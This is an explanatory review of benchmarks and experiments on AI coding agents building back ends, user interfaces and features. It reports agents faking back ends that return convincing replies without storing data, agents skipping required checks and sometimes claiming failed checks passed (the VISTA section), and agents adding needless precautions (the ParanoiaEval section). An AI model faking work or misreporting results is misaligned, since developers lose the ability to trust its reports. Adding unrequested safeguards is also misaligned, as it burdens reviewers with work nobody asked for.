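BaxBench is a benchmark that tests whether AI-written back ends are both correct and secure. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks, across six programming languages, according to *MACGen* (2026). Each back end must pass functional tests before the benchmark runs real attacks against it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) notes that the results are an upper bound on security, since a back end that survives these attacks may have a vulnerability that none of them tested. *AutoBaxBuilder* uses a model to write new applications, tests and attacks, and more than doubles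 the number of applications available.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench runs published in October 2026. The table gives the results for prompts without a security reminder. One run called the model directly, and the other two used an agent with the Python frameworks FastAPI and Flask.

| Run | Worked, out of 28 | Worked and resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
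| Direct call | 26 | 17 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 | 16 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 | 18 |

Most of the back ends worked, but between a quarter and a third of the working ones were open to at least one attack, though they would have passed an ordinary functional test suite.

The study then supplied security requirements in two ways, through a prompt written to match the benchmark's attacks and through a tool that looked up relevant requirements. Both methods raised the secure share of working back ends, but fewer back ends worked. Out of 84 attempts across the three runs, 73 back ends worked without the added requirements, and 51 of those were secure (70%). With one method, 58 worked and 49 of those were secure (84%). With the other, 67 worked and 58 of those were secure (87%). With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference. Still, the totals are a reason to rerun the functional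 tests after asking an agent to make code more secure.

### Front ends with nothing behind them

A more basic failure is a back end that stores nothing. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated website whose form accepts an entry and shows a success message, although no database exists to store the entry. The paper found that agents often built only the visible pages when given a plain request for a website.

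The researchers therefore explicitly told five existing agents to connect to a real PostgreSQL database where the site needed one, and not to use hard-coded or mock data. The trial covered 101 website descriptions and 604 back-end tests. A judging agent sent requests to each back end and decided whether the replies were right. It then checked the database's log to see whether the application had read or saved anything. All the agents in the table used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B from 2025.

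| Agent | Back-end tests passed on replies alone | Passed with real database use |
|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2% | 39.6% |
| OpenHands | 64.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| TDDev, 2025 version | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| Bolt.diy | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| FullStack-Dev, the researchers' own | 83.4% | 77.8% |

The log check lowered the five existing agents' scores by 23 to 34 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also inspected a sample of failures by hand. In 34% of the back-end errors, the application returned a convincing reply without touching the database, and in another 33% the endpoint was missing. In nearly half of the database errors, the database was empty.

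FullStack-Dev divides the work among a planner, a back-end agent and a front-end agent. The back-end agent has a tool that starts the application, sends it one request and returns the reply along with the error log. Without this tool, the score fell from 77.8% to 57.9%, and the back-end agent averaged about 116 steps instead of 75. Giving all the work to a single agent lowered the score to 61.4%. Because the model stayed the same, both results suggest that much of the weakness came from how the agents worked.

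The researchers designed both the winning agent and the benchmark, so FullStack-Dev's lead may be smaller on other benchmarks. The model is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may fake a back end less often. In any case, a developer can easily check for a fake one by saving a record, restarting the application and seeing whether the record is still there.

### Tests that guide the build

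If agents do better when they can try out their own work, a natural next step is to give them acceptance tests, the checks a customer would use to decide whether the application is finished. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a newer version of TDDev, which works in three steps.

1. A model turns the description of the application into a list of tests, each with actions to take and a result that should appear on the page. The user can correct the list.
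2. Once the coding agent has written the application, a testing agent opens it in a browser and carries out the actions.
3. For each failure, the tool reports what the testing agent did, where it got stuck and what it saw. The coding agent uses the report to make repairs.

The researchers tried three arrangements on 20 web applications. In the first, the agent had to get each feature working before starting the next. In the second, it built everything and then repaired the whole project. In the third, it had the testing tools and decided for itself when to use them. The scores below are the share of human-written checks that each finished application passed, with a partial pass counting as half. All the results in this table come from the researchers' own minimal coding agent.

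| Coding model | Testing model | No test feedback | Feature by feature | Whole project | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Same | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Same | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Feedback helped the first two models a great deal. Qwen3.5 gained little or nothing from its own test reports, apparently because it was a poor tester. It often failed to click a button that was there, then reported a fault in the application. It marked 56% of its test runs as failures, compared with 21% when Sonnet did the testing, and the coding agent used up its attempts on needless repairs. Replacing only the tester produced gains of 7 to 9 points, although the evidence for two of the three gains was weak.

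Repairs could also break things that already worked. When MiniMax-M3 repaired whole projects, 14 of the 20 applications got worse at least once between attempts, so it makes sense to keep the best version instead of the last.

The 91.5% score comes from the same human-written checks that the agent had used to repair the application. Agents without test feedback also received those checks in writing, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about behaviour the checks don't cover. When TDDev derived tests from short descriptions of 101 applications, it covered 88.9% of the human-written checks. Many of the omissions were secondary results, such as a confirmation message or an update that must persist. Browser tests also cannot detect whether an application has a database, which is why Lu and colleagues read the logs.

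In a user study, three developers each built one application with Bolt.diy alone and one with TDDev added. With Bolt.diy alone, they spent 4.7 minutes of an average 15.2-minute session testing and giving further instructions. With TDDev, sessions took 18.7 minutes and needed no further instructions, but the count of instructions began only after the developers had corrected the list of tests, so it leaves out some of their work. Developers using TDDev spend less time checking and more time waiting, which is worthwhile if they have something else to do. Three developers are too few to show how large the benefit is.

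### Why enterprise products score so low

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building much larger business software. Each of its 30 tasks is modelled on a real open-source product, such as the forum software Discourse or the appointment scheduler cal.com. The requirements average 4,363 lines per task. An agent gets a prepared computing environment and up to three hours to produce a running application without human help. The benchmark applies 5,370 checks in total.

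Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored highest, at 20.68%. The eight models averaged 11.64% in Claude Code and 9.26% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. These figures are average scores, and an unfinished application can still earn points, although SaaSBench labels them "pass@1", which usually means the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

The scores are low in large part because the checks depend on one another. For example, the notes feature might have ten checks worth ten points each. One tests whether the application starts, another tests login, and the other eight test creating, reading, changing and deleting notes, which requires a successful login. If one wrong setting breaks the login, the application scores only 10%, for starting, even if the code for notes is perfect. Correcting that setting could raise the score to 100%.

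SaaSBench records the eight checks as skipped instead of failed, which helps trace the problem to a single cause, but skipped checks still earn zero points. The rule is defensible because a user can't reach anything behind a broken login either. However, because of this rule, a company can't infer from a score of 21% what share of the features an agent wrote correctly, or how much work remains.

Most of the applications failed early. Ren and colleagues examined 480 groups of related capabilities from two agents. In 63.5% of them, the application never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it opened but was structurally incomplete. Only 3.8% got far enough for unfinished business logic to be the main obstacle. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether an agent can install and connect the parts of a large system from scratch. That problem doesn't arise when a developer asks for one new endpoint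 in an application that already runs.

The same chain of dependencies makes it harder to compare kinds of requirement. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 22.8% on getting the application running, 14.6% on data, 11.6% on permissions and 8.8% on business logic. Permissions might be harder than deployment, but more failures can also prevent a permission check from being reached.

Even a fully working enterprise product would not be a simple CRUD application, because it needs more than a database table and four endpoints. When Ren and colleagues chose their 30 categories, they looked for the problems that set each one apart. They deliberately ignored login, CRUD operations and notifications, because nearly all such products have them. For example, a scheduler must find free time across several calendars and time zones. A billing system must charge the right amount when a customer changes plan halfway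 through the month. An accounting system must keep its debits and credits equal.

The scores are from the spring of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models. Some agents used little of their three hours. GPT-5.4 in OpenHands stopped after about seven minutes on average and scored 7.44%. Agents writing tests similarly stopped before measuring coverage. Ren and colleagues expect the same tools to do better when a person supplies context and rejects mistakes.

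### Code that passes but needs rework

A back end that passes its tests may still take extra time to review. One common complaint is that agents add unnecessary safeguards. In the notes feature, for example, the framework might already reject an empty note before the endpoint runs, yet the agent adds a second check, a fallback value and a test for each.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 200 pairs of tasks in 50 Python and Go projects. The two tasks in a pair differ by one fact that makes a precaution unnecessary. For example, the project may show that its type system already excludes invalid input, or that another program will run the full test suite. The agent has to use this fact to infer that no further precaution is needed.

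When that fact was present, agents took a needless precaution in anywhere from 11.2% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was 21.0%. Tests rarely exposed the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions still completed the task. Twenty experienced developers rated a selection of successful runs without knowing which model produced them. They would have accepted without changes 38% of the results with needless precautions, compared with 78% of the others.

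These rates include unnecessary backups, repeated test runs and requests to confirm a decision, as well as surplus code. The researchers also built each task around a particular temptation, which everyday work may not contain. The most useful finding for a developer is that stating how much checking to do reduced excessive checking from 78.5% of runs to 26.4%. Evidence that a risk could not arise had much less effect, lowering the rate from 39.2% to 30.2%. A request for "one test per endpoint" is therefore likely to work better than a comment explaining why more tests are unnecessary.

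FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, measures quality more broadly, by whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and divide the grading criteria into those that would block a merge and those that concern lesser matters of quality. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets.

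One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the change fails the task. If a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. An endpoint that bypasses a project's shared error handler would cause a similar problem.

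According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions in the second version of the benchmark change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score, because a mergeable change can still lose points on lesser criteria. The two leading models lost about 10 points between versions, and the other two lost about 20. Larger changes may separate models more than small ones do, but the grading also became stricter, which could explain the wider gap. The tasks come from demanding open-source projects, and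 a standard endpoint should be easier to get right.

### How far "simple CRUD works" holds

The claim holds best for small applications.

| What the agent built | Result without a developer |
|---|---|
| One small back end (BaxBench, October 2026) | 23 to 26 of 28 worked, and 16 to 18 also resisted every attack |
| A small web application (Liang and colleagues, three models) | 65% to 75% of checks passed without test feedback, and up to 91.5% with it |
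| An enterprise product (Ren and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7) | 20.68% of the available points |

The trials used different models and scoring, so the table cannot show how much of the decline is due to application size. Arithmetic suggests that size matters a lot. If each part of an application independently has a 95% chance of being right, an application with seven parts has a 70% chance of being entirely right, and one with 100 parts has a chance below 1%. Feedback is valuable because agents that test their own work can repair many of the faults, but only where a test exists to reveal them.

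Even in a small application, some requirements need more checking than others. Agents can reasonably handle endpoints, standard validation and error codes if someone runs the result. Data storage needs a separate check, because an application can return a convincing reply without saving anything. For permissions and business rules, an agent needs an explicit statement of what the company wants, and someone needs to test that the code follows it. For the notes feature, this means adding "only the author may read, change or delete a note" to the request and writing three short tests with two users.

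## Trials of AI-built user interfaces

A program can check most of what a back end does by reading its responses. A user interface needs several kinds of checks, because it also has to look right, respond to the user's actions and work for people who cannot see it.

### From a design to a working screen

A developer may start from a sentence describing the page or from a design file. Many designers draw screens in Figma, whose files record the position, size and style of every element. Suppose a company wants a page where employees request time off, with a form for two dates and the type of leave, chosen from a menu, a count of the days remaining, and a table of earlier requests.

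| Step | On the time-off page | Can one screenshot check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The form sits above the table, with the day count beside it | Yes, for one window size |
| Components | Date fields, a menu and a button from the company's own library | It shows that they are there, but not where their code came from |
| State | The page remembers the chosen dates, shows "sending" while it waits, and updates the day count | Only the state at that moment |
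| Input handling | The form refuses a last day that comes before the first | No |
| Connection to data | A new request is still in the table after a reload | No, because mock data looks the same |
| Other screen sizes | On a phone, the table turns into a list | No, it takes a screenshot at each size |
| Accessibility | A screen reader can announce every field, and the form works without a mouse | Colour contrast and text size, but not labels or keyboard use |

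Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* that a screenshot shows the elements on a page but not the containers that group them. A button may sit 20 pixels below a field because both belong to a container with standard spacing, or because the code fixes the button at that spot. Both versions look the same until someone narrows the window.

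Many benchmarks have relied on comparing pictures of pages, which is easy to do. The survey cites studies in which generated pages scored 0.71 to 0.79 for similarity to the original, measured with the image model CLIP, but only 20% to 52% of the interactions that researchers tried worked.

### Controls that look right and do nothing

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both the looks and the function of applications built by 14 combinations of model and agent. The agents had to build complete applications, including a back end and a database, from Figma designs and written requirements, without human help. Ten were web applications and eight were Android applications. Annotators had marked 8,487 buttons, fields and other interactive components in the designs and recorded what each should do. An automated evaluator looked for these components in the finished applications and tried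 them out. The benchmark dates from May 2026, but the current results include models released up to September.

Each component gets scores from 0 to 1 for localization (whether it is the right kind of control in the right place) and behaviour (whether it does what it should). The joint score is the product of the two, averaged over all components. A submit button in exactly the right place that does nothing scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a working button somewhat out of place might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

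| Model and agent | Web localization | Web behaviour | Web joint | Android joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, Cursor | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 | 0.234 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.270 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.487 | 0.282 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.378 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.642 | 0.543 | 0.447 | 0.182 |

On the web, all but the weakest of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on localization. GPT-6 Astra placed components best but came seventh on the joint score. The pattern is less clear on Android, where five systems scored higher on behaviour.

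A working control loses credit for being out of place, and an application that will not start scores zero for everything in it, so a joint score of 0.553 doesn't mean that 55% of the controls worked. The Android designs also average 72 screens, compared with about 13 pages for the web designs, so more can go wrong in them. Some Android projects failed before any control could be used, for instance because there was an empty folder where the database setup script should have been.

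In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. The web designs average about 325 marked components each, so one unresponsive control is a small part of a typical design. More seriously, 13.6% of the applications had a joint score below 0.2.

The agents also often skipped checks they were told to do. They were supposed to look at the picture of each page before writing it, then compare the finished page with the picture. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened a picture (71.1% for Codex), and in 73.0% it skipped the comparison. In 8.3% of runs, the agent reported that a failed check had passed. One agent building a job board wrote a test script that stopped immediately because a download tool was missing, but the agent still reported a successful login in its closing message.

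It is less certain that opening the pictures would have helped. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the written requirements alone, then added the pictures, then the Figma structure files. The pictures raised the joint score by 0.007 and the structure files lowered it by 0.023. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.1, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The score also excludes colours and typefaces, where a picture would presumably help most. The written description may be enough to determine much of an ordinary web page, because conventions supply the details it omits.

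The evaluator's results agreed fairly well with human judgments. Its localization scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of how faithful the pages were, compared with 0.04 for CLIP's similarity scores. Its results on behaviour matched human inspection in 88% of cases, though that comparison covered only 24 controls.

### High marks and failed applications

For *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 30 software developers and data analysts at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, to learn what developers ask for, and turned the results into 100 written specifications. Each specification comes with a list of tasks the finished application must support. The 764 tasks break down into 2,596 criteria. The agents built only the front end and supplied their own mock data. GPT-5.5 then used each application in a browser and judged it against the criteria.

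The benchmark's two main measures are the average task score, which gives partial credit, and application success, which is all or nothing. Core tasks are the ones a user needs to complete to reach the main goal. An application succeeds if it runs and every core task meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The table gives results for 70 of the specifications, with three runs of each in the OpenHands agent.

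| Model | Average task score | Successful runs | Specifications with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.8% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| Average | 87.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |

Part of the gap between the first two columns arises because each additional task adds another chance of failure, as each additional part does in a back end. The models passed 80.2% of core tasks on average, so three independent core tasks would all pass about 52% of the time.

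A personal-finance dashboard shows how an application can score well on most tasks and still fail. It was meant to let the user transfer money and see the balance, transaction list and budget update to match. In one run, five of the seven tasks scored 100% and two scored 66.7%, for an average of 90.5%. But when the tester entered −5 as the amount, the form silently dropped the minus sign and prompted the user to confirm a transfer of $5. The budget also did not change after a valid transfer. The application was judged a failure because of these two faults, which seems right for software that moves money.

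The success rate depends on the passing threshold the researchers chose. On the 30 specifications they used to choose it, the average success rate was 58.2% at a threshold of 75%, 50.9% at 80% and 44.9% at 90%. The judge's verdicts on individual criteria matched those of human evaluators 83.5% of the time. Results also varied with the agent. GLM-5.3 scored 9 points higher in OpenCode than in OpenHands, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 12 points lower.

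For nearly half the specifications, the same model succeeded in at least one run and failed in another (see the last column of the table). A second attempt is therefore often worthwhile if someone can tell which version works, but runs on the smaller set averaged 59 minutes in OpenHands and 40 minutes in OpenCode.

JoyFrontBench's results seem to contradict VISTA's on what agents find hard because the two benchmarks measure different things. In JoyFrontBench, visual quality scored lowest (70.5%), and prompt response to clicks, drags and typing scored highest (95.3%). VISTA measures appearance by checking whether components are where the designer put them. JoyFrontBench uses written specifications, and its judge compared the look of some applications with a reference version, so an application that looked only as good as the reference got half marks. The behaviour scores also measure different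 things, since a control can respond to a click without updating the rest of the page, as happened with the dashboard.

### Having an agent use the page

Both benchmarks depend on software that operates an interface as a person would. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in detail.

1. The software finds the buttons, fields and links on the page and numbers them on a screenshot.
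2. A model reads the test, looks at the screenshot and chooses one action, such as clicking element 2.
3. The software performs the action and takes a new screenshot.
4. The model continues for up to 15 steps, then rates the test as fully passed, partly passed or failed.

One test of a page that produces stock reports, for example, clicks the download button and checks that a file arrives.

The paper appeared in October 2026, but its scores are out of date because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 46.1% on 149 ordinary pages such as dashboards and social profiles, where a partial pass counted as half. Its code failed to build in 30.4% of cases, which accounts for more than half of the lost points. When the code did build, about half of the tests passed in full and nearly a third in part. The models had to write each page as a single file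 without running it. A coding agent can read the build error and try again, so it would probably avoid many of the build failures.

The testing method remains more useful than the scores. Across pages from three models, human judges agreed with the testing agent on 82 to 86 of 100 samples. The agent was often wrong because it could not find or operate an element, a problem Qwen3.5 also had when it tested its own applications. A team that uses such a tester should therefore check a reported fault by hand before asking for a repair. The agent also tested at only one window size, 1280 by 800 pixels, so it would miss a time-off table that runs off the edge of a phone screen.

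### Changing an existing front end

An agent can choose the structure of a new application, but when it changes an existing one, it has to fit the structure already there and keep the other features working. Web-Bench tests this with 50 projects of 20 tasks each, in which every task builds on the code from earlier tasks. *WebDesignIter* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Web-Bench to compare its own system with general coding agents. The results below are for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

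| Agent | Tasks completed at the first attempt | Within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WebDesignIter | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| OpenHands | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Code | 21.3% | 35.6% |
| SWE-Agent | 20.8% | 25.2% |

Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 14.0% within two attempts. It did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on VISTA, so something in this trial's set-up may have lowered its score.

WebDesignIter keeps a map of how the project's files refer to each other, what each is for and what was decided earlier. For each request it writes a plan and some tests, edits only the lines that need to change, runs the result and updates the map. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, removing the notes about purpose and design lowered first-attempt success from 34.9% to 23.5%, while letting the model rewrite whole files lowered it to 31.4%. In one case of whole-file rewriting, the model overwrote functions from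 the first task while working on the fifth. Breakages of this kind made up 29% of an older agent's unresolved failures and 4% of WebDesignIter's. A team can get some of the same protection by keeping a short description of the project's structure for the agent to read and by rejecting changes that rewrite more code than necessary.

An existing front end usually also has a design system, a shared library of components with standard colours, sizes and rules for using them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that models trained on one design system do poorly with another. It also cites work in which the model that reproduced pages most faithfully wrote the least maintainable code, and 37.7% of its style settings were arbitrary. A button with a hard-coded shade of blue looks correct at first but doesn't update when the company changes its colours.

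*Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes code for the mobile app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Before writing any code, the system looks up the relevant component guidelines and engineering rules. It also breaks the product requirements into pieces, each attached to a particular interface control, and an engineer confirms its interpretation of the requirements before the work continues.

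In a test of only four cases, engineers compared the generated screens with the Figma designs item by item, and 83% to 89% of the items passed. Most failures were small, such as a wrong colour or row spacing that was too tight. In a separate test of behaviour, 15 of 20 cases passed, but engineers had corrected obvious errors along the way, so the 75% pass rate does not measure unaided output. Neither test measured how long those corrections took.

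The Web-Bench and Xiaohongshu figures are far apart largely because the tasks differ. Web-Bench requires a chain of 20 changes, with no developer to fix errors along the way. Adding one page to a well-maintained application with a developer present is closer to the Xiaohongshu trial, but four screens and 20 behaviours from one company are weak evidence of how such work usually turns out.

### Accessibility

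None of these success rates covers accessibility, which most work in the field measures against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Automated checkers can detect some violations, such as an image with no description, but they cannot determine whether a description is useful. An image described as "image" passes the check even though a blind user learns nothing from the description.

Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, looked for faults of this second kind in 300 generated interfaces and reported 541. Vague button labels, such as "Submit" with no hint of what the button submits, made up 27% of them, vague links 26%, poor image descriptions 20%, and meaningless form labels, such as "Field 1", 12%.

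These shares are more reliable than the total. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,086 faults, about twice the total it states. AI models counted the faults. They found 80% to 92% of those the researchers planted, but the paper does not report how often they raised false alarms. Four human experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, partly because some faults depend on context. A button labelled "Submit", for example, may be clear enough on a page with a single form. The interfaces came from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which have all been replaced by newer models.

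*AIMAC*, a public leaderboard, covers somewhat newer models. It is based on audits of pages that the models built in 28 categories. In a version from May 2026, GPT 5.2 Pro had the lowest "accessibility debt" (2.77; lower is better). GPT 5.2 Codex scored 3.05 at about a fiftieth of the cost. The ranking can help someone choose a model, but it does not measure whether a particular person could use the pages.

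Tools that repair accessibility faults are still narrow. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that most research deals with single tasks such as writing image descriptions, spotting violations or suggesting local fixes. The faults recorded in the studies it covers include several that affect routine forms, such as buttons too small to press easily, no visible sign of which field is active, and errors that the page does not identify. According to Zhang and colleagues, about a third of the violations in one benchmark could be found only by looking at the page, not by reading its code.

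### Forms, tables, settings pages and dashboards

Forms, tables of records, settings pages and simple internal dashboards best fit the definition of boilerplate interface work. They use standard components and take a sentence or two to describe. Seating plans with drag-and-drop seats and animated product pages do not qualify.

Business screens made of familiar parts can still be hard for agents to get entirely right. In JoyFrontBench, "Web and Business Interfaces" had the lowest success rate of the five categories, 43.8%, just below vector graphics at 44.4%. The category covers whole applications with their business rules, and the paper does not report results for plain forms and tables separately, so the figure does not show that agents are bad at forms.

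Individual cases suggest that AI assistants have more trouble making a page update correctly than drawing it. One of the four Xiaohongshu screens, a settings page for direct messages, passed 88% of 34 visual checks. One of the JD.com specifications involved a field that, like many settings, takes its value from a template until the user overrides it. Restoring the template's value should also restore the link to the template, so that later changes carry over. In 13 of 15 runs the link was not restored, although the value on the screen could look correct. In the finance dashboard, something on the page failed to update after a transaction, also in 13 of 15 runs.

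For the time-off page, a developer can leave the layout and the standard components to an agent and glance at the result. Checking the rest takes a few deliberate actions:

- Enter a last day that comes before the first.
- Submit a valid request, and see whether the day count and the table both change.
- Reload the page and look for the request.
- Narrow the window to the width of a phone.
- Fill in the form using only the keyboard, with a screen reader on.

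This might take five or ten minutes, which matters little if the page would take a day to build by hand. It matters a lot to a developer who can already produce a working form in 15 minutes with a component library.

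## Timed experiments on small, well-specified tasks

In a timed experiment, researchers give people the same kind of task, let only some of them use an AI assistant, and compare how long they take. This can show how much time the assistant saves, unlike trials of a tool's unaided output, where nobody does the work by hand for comparison.

### What random assignment adds

If developers choose whether to use an assistant, the comparison can be distorted because faster developers may like AI more. Researchers avoid this selection effect by assigning the tool at random. Any difference in the results can then be attributed to the tool rather than to existing differences between the developers, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. In a small trial, random assignment may still put more of the fast developers in one group. Researchers therefore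 report a range of plausible values around the average, usually a 95% confidence interval, and call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

The measured time includes checking and repair, but the amount of checking it includes depends on when the clock stops. In several of these experiments, the clock stops once the code passes the researchers' tests, so a participant can finish without reading the code and the time saved still counts in full.

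### Early results

The best-known experiment comes from GitHub's research on its own product. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster on average, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). About half of the participants earned less than $10,000 a year, so they may not have resembled developers at large firms.

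*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial at Google with a harder task. In the summer of 2024, 96 of the company's engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of code and added a service that logs messages from a fictitious product. They had to search unfamiliar code, follow Google's conventions and update the build and test files. Half of the tools' value in a task like this may come from help with work other than typing, but the three AI features in the trial mainly completed, adapted or rewrote code in the editor.

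Engineers with the AI features took about 21% less time, but the confidence interval was wide. According to Borg and colleagues, the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for proficiency and task familiarity. Both trials predate the widespread use of coding agents, and their figures are now mostly of historical interest.

### Adding a feature to a Java web application

Between October 2024 and January 2025, Borg and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to CRUD work. It used RecipeFinder, a web application of about 2,500 lines written with Spring Boot, a standard Java framework. In the first phase, developers extended the recipe search to handle a time as well as a text query. Changing a read operation in an existing application like this is a common request in business software.

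Of the 151 people who completed one of the two phases, 95% were professional developers. They worked remotely with their usual tools, and their code had to pass acceptance tests. The first phase produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. Copilot was the most common assistant, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Among habitual AI users, the estimated reduction was 55.9% after adjusting for Java skill, with a plausible range of roughly 31% to 77%.

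These figures are weaker evidence than they look because participants in this phase were not randomly assigned to use AI. Borg and colleagues put people who already used and liked assistants in the AI group, partly so that participants would follow the rules. The AI group had slightly more Java beginners, which would tend to slow it down, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

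The comparison also leaves out most of those who struggled or lost interest, because only about a third of the people assigned to the first phase submitted a working solution. Nearly half of the participants across both phases took breaks, which made their recorded times useless, so the researchers asked them to estimate how long they had worked to the nearest half hour. Participants who were enthusiastic about AI might have remembered the work as shorter than it was.

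The 30.7% time saving is still useful as a rough guide, since it comes from experienced developers doing a realistic task. It would cut about 55 minutes from a feature that takes three hours without an assistant.

### When another developer takes over

The second phase, in which nobody used an assistant, tested whether the time saved was offset by extra work for the next developer. This time, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned each of 75 new developers a solution from the first phase, written either with or without AI, and asked them to add cost to the search.

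| Result after the second phase | Original code written with AI | Original code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median line coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the four differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the 37-minute gap in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A separate analysis found that code begun by a habitual AI user had a quality advantage of 0.10 points out of 10, which is too small for a maintainer to notice.

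The result is reassuring but does not prove that AI-assisted code is equally easy to maintain. The researchers calculated that they needed 128 developers in this phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

When developers added the cost rule to AI-assisted code, 18% introduced a long compound condition, compared with 3% of those who added it to code written without AI. The second group more often introduced long lists of simple values passed between methods (26%, compared with 8%). Both patterns make code somewhat harder to read, but neither had a detectable effect on completion time.

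The volume of code may matter more. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each in the first phase, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. A colleague would need a long time to review that change, but the experiment had no reviewers, so the results don't include that time.

### Speed and understanding

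When an agent writes the code, the developer who submits it may need time to learn it, just as a colleague taking it over would.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes each to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that gave only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

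The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
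| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is the least worrying, because people naturally recognise code they have typed. The gap in identifying a snippet's purpose matters more to anyone who has to repair the code. The two groups did equally well on the last question, which is perhaps the most practical.

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win, using only the chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others, although they had started with better code. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better starting point raised their scores by about 18 percentage points and weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates are based on correlations between scores, so they are less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

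How students used the agent also seemed to matter. About 79% of their prompts just copied the task requirements. Students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically, but the first group also knew more about web development beforehand.

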